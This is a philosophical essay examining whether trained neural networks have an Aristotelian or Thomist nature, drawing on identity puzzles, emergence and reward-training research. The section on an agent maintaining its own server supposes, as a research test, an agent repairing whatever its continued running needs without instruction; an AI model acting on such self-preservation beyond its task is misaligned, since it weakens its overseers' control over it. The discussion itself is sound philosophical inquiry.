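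Letting the model run without prompts would not show that it has its own source of change, any more than winding a toy's spring further would. A better sign comes from Waterlow, who notes that an animal sometimes acts as a whole against the natural tendency of one of its parts, as when a heavy animal jumps. This sign would not be enough on its own, because a puppet can raise a wooden arm that would naturally fall. Researchers would also have to find that the running network kept itself in a certain condition when they disturbed it, and that this condition mattered for keeping the network working, not only for producing the answer a user wanted.

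### A model that adapts within a conversation

A user can make up a word, explain it, and find the model using it correctly a page later. The weights have not changed, but the conversation now includes the explanation, and the model's internal activity depends on it as well as on the latest question.

This case comes closest to that of water and fire. The same explanation would have no useful effect on a network with random weights, so only something with the right organization could undergo the change. The network as such therefore has a capacity to change in a particular way when the right cause is present, but the user, acting from outside, causes the particular change.

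However, the result of the change does not stay in the network. The operators' software stores the conversation and presents it to the network again at each step. Another copy of the model, given the whole conversation, will use the new word just as well. If the operators delete the conversation, nothing of it remains in the weights.

Aquinas would also ask whether the material has a natural capacity for the change. The silicon has none, and the trained network acquired its capacity from an optimizer, a large amount of human writing, and a company that wanted a model able to follow explanations. Evidence of an inner principle would be models adapting towards the same end in all sorts of conversations, with nothing common to their users, training data or developers' aims that could explain it. At present they adapt towards whatever the user has asked for, within the limits their developers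 set.

### A model that goes on learning

Suppose a company keeps adjusting a network's weights after release, using each day's conversations. The network itself then undergoes lasting change and continues to grow for as long as it is in use, so training and use are no longer separate stages.

The optimizer still makes the changes, and the company still chooses the error measure. Even if the two programs run on the same machine around the clock, the optimizer is no more part of the network's nature than medical skill is part of being a patient when a doctor treats himself. If the company stopped the optimizer, the network would go on answering as it did the day before, whereas a plant that loses the power to feed itself dies. Aristotle says that nothing generates itself, but that once a thing has come into being it increases itself. Here, the people running the network and the program they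 use produce the increase.

The case for an internal source of change would be stronger if the network produced its own weight changes while doing its ordinary work, and could not work without doing so. The source of the changes would then no longer be a separate program that somebody could remove or replace, though the purpose of the changes would still matter.

Stavrianeas discusses Sean Kelsey's proposal that art and nature resemble two kinds of authority Aristotle describes. Art is like a master's rule over a slave, which is for the master's good, and nature is like a teacher's direction of a pupil, which is for the pupil's good. On this view, a change is natural when the good it produces belongs to the thing that changes, even if the cause is outside it. Weight changes that keep customers subscribed would then belong to art, because the good they produce is the company's.

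Stavrianeas objects that this would make some unnatural things natural. Daedalus benefited from flying from Crete on wings he had made, and a patient who recovers by luck benefits too, so both the flight and the recovery would count as natural. For living things, Stavrianeas requires that the form also be part of the cause. If the same requirement applied to a network that rewrites its own weights, the changes would have to come from its organization and preserve or complete it, not just benefit it by chance.

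### An agent that looks after its own workspace

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can run programs, read the results and choose its next step. A company might tell an agent to maintain the server that the agent runs on. The agent deletes old files when the disk is nearly full, restarts a program that has crashed and installs an update. If it did none of this, it would eventually stop running, so it seems to keep itself going, as an animal does by finding food.

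An AI agent that repairs the server it runs on is like Aristotle's doctor who cures himself. The doctor's skill is in treating patients, and he happens to be the patient. Similarly, the company could assign the agent to a different server, where it would do the job equally well, or assign a human administrator to the agent's server. The agent's internal organization determines how it makes repairs, but the people who gave it the task determine whether it repairs its own server. They also supply the electricity and replace worn-out chips.

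Researchers could test this by giving the agent an unrelated task and damaging its workspace in a way that did not affect the task. If the agent repaired only what the task needed, its upkeep would serve the task. If it regularly repaired whatever its own continued running needed, without being instructed to, that would be some evidence of an inner principle. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the training data contain many stories about machines that protect themselves, as well as instructions for maintaining servers. Researchers would have to show that the agent was not simply reproducing these.

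### Models that help to train successors

Suppose Anthropic has Claude write training code and run experiments for the next version of Claude, under human supervision. Claude would then be helping to produce its successor, which one could compare to Aristotle's saying that a human being comes from a human being.

An olive tree does not make itself any more than Claude does, so the relevant difference is in how the parent produces the offspring. An olive tree passes on its form through the activity natural to olive trees. When Claude writes training code or runs an experiment, it does not pass on its own organization. The next model may have a different architecture, and if its training starts from random weights, an optimizer has to produce a new organization. The two models share a family name mainly because the same company makes both.

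A company can train a new model to reproduce an older one's answers, which comes closer to passing on a form. Copying the weights file passes the form on completely, as self-copying programs show in a simpler way. In both cases, though, another program does the training or copying, and it would do the same for any other model that somebody gave it.

Claude's contribution is also hard to describe as begetting in Aristotle's terms. If Claude has the art of building models, which requires knowledge of causes, then the successor is a product of art whose maker happens to be a machine. If Claude doesn't have the art, it is a tool that the people at Anthropic use in practicing theirs. The remaining possibility is that Claude produces models by nature and without art, as a swallow builds a nest. That assumes Claude already has a nature, which is the point in dispute.

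Running without human supervisors would not show that a network has its own source of change, since a watermill also grinds flour while the miller sleeps. A long series of models, each building the next, would not show it either. Aristotle says that when a ball rebounds from a wall, the real cause of its motion is the thrower, not the wall, and a Thomist can say that the company throws the ball and each model is another wall. To answer the Thomist, one would need models that produced others with the same organization because of what they were, without being assigned to do so, and regularly enough to rule out chance. Each new model would also have to take over its own development, as a son manages his own house after leaving his father's.

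Stavrianeas thinks even this would not be enough. He imagines "miraculous automata" that make all their own changes and reproduce, and he denies that they have an inner principle of their own, because its source would ultimately lie in human intelligence. On this view, no result could show that a network has a nature. But his reason depends entirely on where the automata came from, and it seems to exclude too much. Chemists can make water on purpose, and Feser still counts it as natural. Stavrianeas could reply that hydrogen and oxygen were already disposed to become water, so the chemists only brought them together. But then the disposition makes the water natural, whatever the chemists intended, and we would have to judge the automata by their dispositions too.

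## What is the matter of a neural network, and what is its form?

To judge something by its dispositions, we need to know which thing has them. People use "the network" for at least four things: a chip that does the calculating, a file of weights on a disk, the process that runs when a computer reads the file, and a service such as a chatbot. Switching off the computer ends the process but leaves the chip and the file. If the company puts a new model behind its chatbot, the service continues under the same name with a different file. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats such things as nested, each serving as matter for the next, but an inner source of change would still have to belong to one of them.

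### What would be doing the thinking?

The philosopher Eric Olson believes that people who debate machine intelligence have neglected a similar question. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he supposes for the sake of argument that the right program could produce real thought, and asks what the thinker would be. We can ask the same about any other ability people ascribe to a network.

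The obvious candidate for the matter of a neural network is the computer, a physical object made of metal, plastic and silicon. If so, a computer that runs a thinking program for an hour is intelligent for that hour and then stops being intelligent. Many people would prefer to say that the program brings a new being into existence, and that erasing the data destroys it. They may also think that this being could move to another computer by data transfer, which hardware cannot do.

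Olson considers several ways to save these intuitions:

- The thinker might be a new object made of the same matter as the computer, as a statue is made of a lump of clay. But then two objects could be physically alike in every respect, with the same history and surroundings, although only one of them thought.
- The thinker might be the program. Olson imagines a program called Think 1.3 that two people download. If it is happy on one machine and unhappy on the other, a single thinker is both happy and not happy. A program also exists as soon as someone has written it, even if no computer ever runs it.
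- The thinker might be the bundle of electrical events that occur while the program runs. Olson replies that if thoughts think, we might as well say that dances dance.
- The thinker might be a stretch of the computer's career, as adolescence might be a part of a man. But then the computer would also be intelligent during that stretch, so there would be two thinkers where we wanted one.

Olson therefore prefers the hardware answer, though he finds it hard to say which hardware. Nobody would include the keyboard, but if the thinker consists only of the circuits directly involved in thinking, it is "a thin, spidery thing" that weighs an ounce or two. And if seeing and remembering use different circuits, nothing can both see and remember. The question is easier for organisms, because an organism's life determines what belongs to it. Olson's blood nourishes his hands but not his gloves, so only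 his hands are parts of him.

The hardware answer supports the Thomist view, because if the computer existed before anyone loaded the weights and still exists after someone erases them, the weights are only an accidental form. The "grown" view depends instead on the intuition that a new being begins when the program runs or when training ends. Olson doesn't prove that there is no such being, but he finds problems each time he tries to say what it would be.

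### Three ways to divide a network

Applying Aristotle's terms to a network also requires deciding what counts as its matter and what counts as its form. There are at least three candidates.

| Matter | Form | What the analysis explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon with its electrical states | The weights | Why erasing a model leaves the machine unharmed | Very different hardware can hold the same weights |
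| The architecture | The trained weights | What stays the same during training and what changes | An architecture is already an organization |
| The training data | The organization that training produces | Why a network's abilities depend so much on its data | The data stay outside the network |

The analysis that treats silicon as the matter is the closest to Aristotle's analysis of the bed. But the form can't be exactly the list of numbers in the file, as a small example shows. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025) distinguishes an architecture from an "instance" of it, which also has definite weights and biases (constants added to each neuron's weighted inputs). An architecture with two inputs, three hidden neurons between input and output, and one output needs six weights leading into the hidden layer, three leading out, and four biases. The architecture leaves these 13 numbers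 unspecified, and an instance supplies them.

Suppose someone swaps two of the hidden neurons, together with all their weights and biases. The numbers in the file change places, but the network gives the same output for every input. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, so six different files can describe the same organization. That organization is a better candidate for the form than any one of the files.

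It is natural to treat the architecture as matter, because it persists through training while the weights change. Aristotle offers some support for this view, since he compares a genus to matter that its specific differences divide, and says that mathematical objects have "intelligible matter". But he also holds that mathematicians study their objects apart from change. If a network is just an architecture with numbers filled in, it is a mathematical object and, like a triangle, cannot have an inner source of change. The question of whether it has a nature arises only for a machine in which the network's organization is physically present, and the matter of that machine includes silicon.

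The training data are not the matter of a language model, although people do say that such a model is made out of text. The matter of an artifact either remains in it, as wood does in a bed, or is used up in making it, as flour is in bread. The training data neither enter the network nor get used up. After training, the company has as much text as before and can train another network on it. A network can memorize passages and reproduce them, but it then contains a copy, not the original text. The text is more like the examples that an apprentice copies, which belong among the sources of the change.

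### One model on a thousand machines

Suppose a company runs one language model on 1,000 machines. The model is too large for a single machine, so each running copy occupies eight, and each copy handles 160 conversations at a time. The company then has one set of weights, 125 running copies, 1,000 machines and 20,000 conversations. It isn't obvious which of these we should count to get the number of networks.

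Philosophers have begun to discuss this problem in connection with minds. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) starts from Chalmers's (2025) list of things a mind might belong to: the model, a physical instance of it on particular hardware, or a virtual instance, which is roughly the processing for one conversation, wherever it takes place. Chalmers objects to the model partly because it doesn't change during a conversation. Physical instances are awkward candidates because several machines may share the work of one conversation while a single chip works on many.

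Operators also sometimes switch a conversation from one model to another, which would produce two virtual instances and perhaps two minds. Chalmers avoids this with a fourth candidate, the "thread", a series of virtual instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance even when the model changes. They argue that the model's attention heads connect the stages of a conversation more richly than a transcript could.

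Copying alone does not show that a network lacks a nature. A grower can take a thousand cuttings from one olive tree, and each will become a tree with the same kind of form. Divisibility doesn't show this either. Aristotle noticed that some plants and insects keep living after they are cut apart, and concluded that the soul in them is actually one but potentially many. Our company could therefore have 125 things with the same kind of form.

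It is harder to say what makes each copy a single thing. Suppose a copy of the model runs on a group of eight machines and one breaks down. The copy stops, and the company's software transfers its 160 conversations to other copies, with at most a short pause for the users. By contrast, when an olive cutting dies, the neighbouring tree does not continue its growth. If an engineer then repairs the machine and reloads the file, nothing in the machine determines whether the old copy has come back or a new one has replaced it, and the company has no reason to care.

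*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues from such cases that a subject persists only where later processes causally inherit the consequences of earlier ones. The speaker in a conversation seems continuous partly because the software around the model keeps reconstructing it. In the paper's example, a chatbot tells a user, "Yesterday changed me," but if the weights are the same as they were two days ago, only a stored record changed.

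Perhaps a shared character unites the copies, since all 125 may be equally polite, cautious and prone to using lists. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways of thinking about an AI system's self: as a character, the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, or a system that includes its surroundings. The paper warns, however, that finding a way to control a recurring disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, does not establish that there is one persisting subject. Similarly, a thousand beds from one workshop may share a style without being a single thing.

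### Sameness by function

Engineers and regulators need a practical answer to some of these questions. A hospital may want to know whether the diagnostic system it uses today is the one that it tested last year. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes criteria for this. On his account, an AI system usually consists of hardware and software, and a trained model is only one of its parts. Two systems of the same kind are identical at a given time if and only if they meet three conditions:

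1. They perform the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data.
2. They have the same commitments, for example to a certain accuracy or to fairness between groups.
3. They fulfil these commitments to an equal level.

In Ferrario's simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. A system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 otherwise. Two systems with accuracies of 95% and 91% are therefore identical, but they stop being identical if the weaker one drops to 89%. Two parcel-sorting machines can also be identical even if they contain different neural networks, while two copies of one diagnostic tool stop being identical if a hospital retrains its copy carelessly and makes it worse.

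If Ferrario is right, the weights do not determine an AI system's identity. But his two sorting machines can sort two parcels at the same moment, so there are two of them. His criteria are better for deciding when one system can replace another than for counting systems. They also depend on people, who choose the commitments and set the 90% threshold. Symons (2010), in *The Individuality of Artifacts and Organisms*, argues that such dependence is typical of artifacts, whose individuality, unlike an organism's, comes mostly from the function a designer selected. Ferrario's theory fits that description well, but it isn't independent evidence that networks are artifacts, because he assumes that they are.

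### Two tests for a substantial form

Thomists have a different way to decide whether something is a thing in its own right. They ask whether the whole has powers that do not derive from its parts, and whether the parts lose their independent existence in the whole. Eleonore Stump, a scholar of Aquinas, applies both tests to a water molecule and an axe.

Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a water molecule by sharing electrons. As Stump (2012) explains in *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics*, this changes the structure of all three atoms and leaves the oxygen side slightly negative and the hydrogen side slightly positive. This uneven charge lets the molecule form weak bonds with other water molecules, which give water its strong surface tension and help make it a good solvent. The separate atoms could not form these bonds, even with all their powers added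 together. The head and handle of an axe, by contrast, are the same metal and wood they were before being fitted together, and the axe weighs exactly as much as the two combined.

Taken literally, the test of new powers is too easy to pass. Rooney (2023) quotes an earlier definition by Stump, on which a whole is emergent if its properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually outside the whole. A hammock seems to qualify, because no loose vine can hold a sleeper off the ground. Feser says that the hammock's powers reduce to those of the vines and Tarzan's intention to use them as a hammock. But the vines hold a sleeper up because they are knotted together, whatever Tarzan intends, so the reduction works only if it includes their arrangement.

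The test of independent existence separates the cases better. The living vines in Tarzan's hammock are still vines, and being part of a hammock is incidental to what they are. In a discussion below his article on nature and art, Feser says that an eye or a cell in a healthy body is not a separate thing, because the form of the whole animal makes it what it is. Stump also uses this test to distinguish substances from artifacts. She says that the components of an artifact keep the configuration they had in isolation.

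### Abilities that only the trained whole has

Only the trained addition network as a whole can add two numbers and give the remainder. No single neuron can do this, and neither can the same network with random weights. But Nanda and colleagues derived the ability from the parts and their arrangement, so it resembles the hammock's ability to hold a sleeper.

Nobody can explain most of a large language model's abilities in this way or give a short account of how it reaches its answers, but its parts and their arrangement still determine those answers. Each time the model answers a question, a computer calculates the answer from the weights and the prompt in many small steps, which a person could do by hand with enough time and paper. This counts against taking the abilities to be irreducible, as a defender of the "grown" view might.

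The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this weak emergence. A weakly emergent power follows from the small-scale facts, but only through a long and complicated derivation, such as a step-by-step simulation. For Bedau, we need to mention the whole only because our explanations would otherwise be unmanageable. Stump points out that Aquinas makes a stronger claim, that the form of the whole gives it additional powers. The surprising abilities of language models closely fit Bedau's description, and there is no sign that they are emergent in Aquinas's stronger sense.

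A regular pattern that appeared in the weights regardless of the training data would be more interesting, because it could not come from the texts. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) looks for such patterns, treating a network as a physicist treats a complex material. The paper starts with small random weights and examines whether tiny differences grow into large-scale order during training. Such a pattern would help the defender against the charge that data determine everything. It would not pass the test of new powers, however, because the paper defines small units and derives the large pattern from their interactions.

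A network does no better on the test of independent existence. An engineer can take several consecutive layers out of a network and run them separately, and they will turn the same inputs into the same outputs as before. A gear taken out of a watch no longer helps to tell the time, but it is still the same gear. In the same way, a feature for Texas no longer has anything to do with Texas when it is cut off from the rest of the model, but it has lost only its function. The layers are in any case only stages of a calculation. The physical parts are transistors, and chip designers take great care to make them switch in the same way whatever program is running.

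### Would an olive tree pass?

An opponent can object that organisms may fail these tests too. In the nineteenth century, some philosophers thought the properties of water were emergent because nobody could explain them from hydrogen and oxygen. Their successors largely dropped the idea when physics and chemistry seemed able to explain them. If biochemists one day explain everything an olive tree does by its molecules, all the tree's powers will derive from its parts. The Thomist would then have to call the tree an artifact or a heap, or else admit that the test doesn't detect substantial forms.

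Stump answers that "the properties of the parts" can mean either the properties the parts have on their own or the properties they have as members of the whole. A protein's folded shape, for example, may depend on enzymes, so we might not be able to predict it from what the protein's components do by themselves. If we describe the components as they are in the folded protein, we can explain the shape, but only because our description already includes the arrangement. In Stump's view, then, biochemists can explain a tree by its molecules and still be relying on the tree's form.

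But a defender of the "grown" view can say the same about a network. The weights explain the network's behavior only when they are in their places, so this explanation also relies on a form. The same is true of the vines in a hammock. Stump's distinction shows that chemistry does not refute the claim that organisms have substantial forms, but it doesn't by itself show that networks lack them.

The Thomist therefore needs a stronger claim. According to Simpson's *Hylomorphism* (2023), a composite thing has irreducible powers only if its form transforms its matter, so that the powers of its parts are grounded in the whole. Stump similarly thinks that a power of a whole water molecule may explain the motion of a particle in it when the powers of the particles would not. This claim is much harder to establish. An opponent will say that an electron obeys the same laws inside a tree as outside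 it, and Stump presents her account as a comparison of positions, not a proof that Aquinas was right.

The Thomist can deny that networks are substances without winning that argument about trees. If a substance's form must transform its parts, a network is not a substance, because a transistor that responded differently to the same voltages under different programs would be defective. If no form transforms its parts, the Thomist loses a reason for calling olive trees substances, but this gives no reason to call a network a substance.

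A defender of the view that a trained network has a substantial form might do better to look for a form that maintains itself than for irreducible powers. In *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism*, Koons treats a substantial form as a power that the structure gives to the elements, and that causes the whole to come into being and persist. An olive tree fits this description even if chemists can explain every step, because it keeps its organization while replacing its own material. The charges that represent a model's weights in a computer's working memory leak away unless a circuit keeps rewriting them. That circuit is part of the memory hardware and rewrites any other stored data in the same way, so this is not a case of the model maintaining itself.

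## Training compared with medicine, farming and teaching

An olive tree grows and maintains itself, though it may need a grower to water it and cut away dead wood. The grower's help doesn't make the tree an artifact. If training helps a network in a similar way, the engineers' part in it wouldn't make the network an artifact either. The pope's word "cultivated" suggests this comparison, as does the habit of saying that engineers "teach" a model.

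### Arts that build and arts that assist

In the *Summa Theologiae*, under the heading *Whether one man can teach another?*, Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of art. A house gets its form only from art, but a sick man may recover either through medicine or by nature alone. Medicine is therefore a cooperative art, one that helps nature reach a result it can sometimes reach by itself. The body is the principal agent of the cure, and the doctor helps by strengthening it and supplying the food and drugs it uses to heal.

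In *Question Eleven*, from an earlier work on truth, Aquinas explains the difference by whether the thing being changed already has the power to bring about the change. A sick body has enough power to restore its own health, so the doctor only has to assist it. Air, in the physics of his day, could become fire but had no power to do so by itself, so the fire that ignited it was the principal cause.

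Farming belongs in the same group as medicine. An objector in the same text cites Augustine's comparison of a human teacher to a farmer with a tree, and argues that farmers cultivate trees but do not make them. Aquinas agrees that such help comes from outside but still counts it as real help.

Pruning can cooperate with a plant's natural growth or work against it. In Feser's example, Tarzan prunes the living lianas that form his hammock to stop their natural growth from spoiling its shape. An olive tree would bear some fruit without pruning, and a grower prunes it so that it will bear more.

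In a cooperative art, something in the patient has to do the main work, even if it would have failed alone. A badly broken bone may never set straight without a surgeon, yet the body still knits it together. We therefore shouldn't ask only whether a thing would have succeeded without help.

### What a teacher leaves to the pupil

Aquinas places his account of teaching between two others. In the first, which he associates with the Persian philosopher Avicenna, an immaterial intelligence puts knowledge into our minds, and everything else only prepares us to receive it. In the second, the soul has all its knowledge from the start, and a teacher removes whatever hides it, as a file removes rust from iron. Aquinas thinks both accounts give the teacher too small a role.

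Aquinas himself holds that pupils begin with "seeds of knowledge", such as axioms and the notion of being, which the mind grasps immediately. These seeds contain everything else pupils can learn, but only potentially. A teacher offers examples and intermediate steps, or shows how a conclusion follows from its principles when the pupil cannot connect them alone. In geometry, the teacher can draw an extra line and point to two equal angles, but the pupil has to see why they prove the theorem. A pupil who just takes the teacher's word for it has what Aquinas calls opinion or faith, not knowledge.

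Aquinas places the main power in the pupil because people also discover things without a teacher. *Aquinas and Catholic Universities* describes the teacher in Aquinas's account as someone who speeds up the pupil's own research. But Aquinas denies that someone who discovers something alone is his own teacher, because a teacher must already have the knowledge that the pupil lacks.

### Bread and the power of fire

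Art can also use nature as a tool. Aquinas discusses this in an article on the Eucharist, *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament*. An objector argues that bread is artificial, so its form must be accidental. Aquinas replies that art can produce substantial forms, including those of frogs and snakes, though not by its own power. Bakers produce the substantial form of bread by the power of fire, which bakes the flour and water.

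Rota (2004) uses neglected passages in Aquinas to challenge the usual view that Aquinas never counts an artifact as a substance. Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, report that Rota concludes art working through natural principles can produce substances, so some artifacts are substances because of their form. They also cite an early text in which Aquinas says art uses nature "as an instrument". This reverses the relation in medicine, where the patient's nature uses what the doctor provides.

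Scholars disagree about whether a product of craft can be a substance. Jeffrey Brower accepts Rota's reading but thinks Aquinas is contrasting two ways of producing things rather than two kinds of thing. Bread would then be a substance that people happen to produce. Marmodoro and Page argue that a substance's form must be solely responsible for what the whole and its parts are, and that a craftsman's contribution compromises this. On their view, even a product as unified as a substance would owe its unity partly to something other than its form.

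They object to Feser by asking whether a magician's frog has its froglike tendencies from within or from the magician. Feser could answer that the frog will catch flies whatever the magician wants. The case seems harder for their own view, which implies that a conjured frog differs in its unity from a hatched one that behaves identically. Brower's reading avoids this difficulty and fits Papandreou's distinction between a thing's origin and what governs it afterwards.

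On any of these readings, natural powers must produce the new form, as fire does when it bakes bread. Natural powers don't produce a new form in the silicon in a data centre, so a network is unlike bread, though it might still be like a patient or a pupil.

### Can a network with random weights be a pupil?

A network with random weights never improves on its own. Needing outside help would not matter if something in the network then produced most of the improvement, as the body does most of the healing after a surgeon sets a bone. In training, however, the optimizer produces most of the improvement.

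Pretraining doesn't require the network to get anything right. The training program can adjust the network towards each token in the training text, however little probability the network assigned to it. It can therefore move the network towards good French or consistently bad arithmetic. This is closer to fire igniting air than to a doctor treating a patient, and closer still to building, since Aquinas thought that air at least had a natural capacity to become fire.

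A defender of the "grown" view could treat the network and the optimizer together as the pupil and the training data as the teacher. Nanda and colleagues supplied only sums and remainders, and the network and optimizer arrived at the rotation method, which none of the examples explained. Aquinas also expects pupils to learn more than the teacher presents.

However, his pupils judge what they hear by principles they already grasp, so they can notice when a proof fails. The network and optimizer have no such principles. If the researchers had made every remainder in their table one too high, the same procedure would have fitted the network to the wrong answers.

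### Does reward training add abilities or draw them out?

A pretrained model is more like a pupil than an untrained network is, because it already has dispositions that further training can use. Reinforcement learning depends on these dispositions, because it has nothing to strengthen if none of the model's attempts at a problem earns a reward. Similarly, a doctor cannot heal a body that has no capacity to recover.

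Researchers disagree about what this training contributes. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making a model more likely to produce behaviour already accessible to it and extending what it can do. It argues that whether a model is trained on example answers or on rewards does not by itself determine which of these happens.

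Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They gave each model up to hundreds of attempts at a problem, sometimes more, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the set within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

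Wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, so the researchers also read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult school problems that an original model had solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. During one model's training, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that current reward training makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

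Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the internal features of a small model and reached a similar conclusion. A short period of reward training mostly strengthened features for layout, such as step breaks and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers strengthened these features directly in the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reward training. Accuracy measured without regard to format changed much less. When another model had to give its single most likely answer, it solved 29 problems only after reward training, but the original version solved all 29 within 64 varied attempts. However, when the researchers trained the first model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy apart from format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer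 training seems to have improved its reasoning too.

### Problems that the original model never solved

Critics of Yue and colleagues have looked for problems that the original model fails to solve however often it tries. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in an invented programming language. Their starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because the model produced none. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

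Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled all the data used to train their model. They trained it on rules for replacing strings of letters, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. Before reward training, the model solved none of 32 problems from the two hardest of five levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it regularly solved such problems within 16 attempts.

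The model's new ability was to combine familiar steps into shortcuts. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a". Pretraining had included the single steps but not the shortcuts. The problems were hard partly because the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed.

The earlier stages of training may also affect the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights and applied reward training at various points during pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, reward training raised the model's success on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, though some repeat runs at that stage showed no improvement. Reward training applied directly to a pretrained model increased its success both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. When the model had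 first learned to imitate example answers, reward training increased its success on a single attempt but reduced its success within 32.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that imitation, not reward training, causes the narrowing. This can't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also applied rewards directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Their original models also often needed more than 32 attempts to outperform the trained ones.

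*MATH-Beyond* (2025) supports a more modest version of the critics' claim. It tests models on problems that their original versions failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and finds that existing reward-trained models have improved only slightly. Models that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better, as Yue and colleagues also found.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes that both sides are right about different starting points. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Small models learned different amounts about these operations, then received the same reward training on problems that combined them. The table gives their success on a single attempt before and after that training.

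| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Before reward training, Gemma had solved none of the test problems, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reward training to work on, which would explain Gemma's jump from zero. The other two models had mastered both operations but learned nothing from rewards until they had seen some mixed examples.

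All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and several used artificial tasks. They support Qu's view that reward training needs something to start from and can sometimes build on it as well as make it more reliable.

### Where the comparison with teaching holds and fails

If reward training only draws out solutions the model already has, it resembles a view of teaching that Aquinas rejects, on which the teacher only removes obstacles to knowledge the pupil already has. Aquinas thinks pupils start with only the beginnings of the knowledge they acquire, which fits the critics' results better. A model that combines familiar steps into a new shortcut seems to learn in a similar way. So evidence that training adds abilities does not count against comparing it with teaching.

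Reward training is more like discovery than instruction. The engineers need only a way to check the answer, so the model doesn't have to see a worked solution, like a student who has only the answers at the back of the book. Partial credit is closer to a teacher's help, since it divides a hard problem into stages. Training on example answers looks most like instruction, but the model may merely be copying them.

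The pupil's "seeds" have no exact counterpart in a model, however. Aquinas's pupil moves from principles he already understands to conclusions that follow from them. Some of Qu's models learned F alone and then saw 300 mixed examples. They still failed almost every time when asked to perform G by itself, yet they could sometimes use it correctly inside a longer problem, and reward training raised their success on those problems to between 17% and 40%. These models could handle some of the conclusions without being able to use one of the principles separately.

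A pretrained model can produce a correct answer without help, and Yue and colleagues showed how often it does. But its attempts do not change its weights, so they do not make it more reliable. The optimizer turns an occasional success into a lasting ability, whereas a recovering patient's own body produces lasting health.

The best sign of an inner tendency would be improvement in the same direction under very different treatments. Du and colleagues mention earlier work in which spurious rewards improved accuracy, apparently by drawing out habits the model acquired in pretraining. This is a little like a patient recovering on the wrong medicine, and it suggests that the pretrained model, rather than the reward, determines the direction of some improvements. Whether the model has a nature then depends on what those habits are.

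### A nature, or an earlier product of art?

An art can draw out a thing's existing disposition even if the thing has no nature. A piano tuner can improve a piano's sound only because the piano already has strings and a soundboard, but a piano maker put them there. A pretrained model could likewise be an artifact that serves as material for further art, as lumber does in McInerny's example of the house.

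Bansal and colleagues provide evidence that people can produce even a model's capacity to improve through reward training. They compared how two changes to pretraining affected results on harder mathematics problems. Making the model four times as large raised its scores but did little to increase the gain from reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original 50 billion increased that gain substantially.

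This doesn't settle the matter, because breeders can also produce wheat that responds better to fertilizer. That wheat still has a nature, because it uses the fertilizer to grow and to ripen its own seed. A pretrained model doesn't use reward training in a comparable way. The training produces better answers for the people who want them, but nothing yet indicates that these answers help the model keep or complete its own organization.

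A tree that loses a branch may grow another, but a model does not recover lost abilities by itself. Bansal and colleagues found that training on example answers lowered performance on six general tests by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, whereas reward training left it almost unchanged. The lowered scores will stay down until someone changes the model's weights again.

A pretrained model's dispositions are therefore more like a piano's than a patient's. They are real, but engineers have to develop and repair them. Calling them an earlier product of art is still awkward, because art in Aristotle's sense works from knowledge. A sawyer knows the shape of the plank he is cutting, whereas Yue and colleagues had to sample models hundreds of times to find out what pretraining had left in them.

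## Can someone make a thing whose form they do not know?

Aristotle says that art produces the things whose form is already in the artist's soul. In one of his examples, a doctor reasons backwards from health. If the patient is to be healthy, his body must be in an even state. For that it needs warmth, which the doctor can produce by rubbing. Aristotle calls the reasoning "thinking" and everything from the rubbing onwards "making". In the same way, a brick house comes from the form of the house in the builder's mind.

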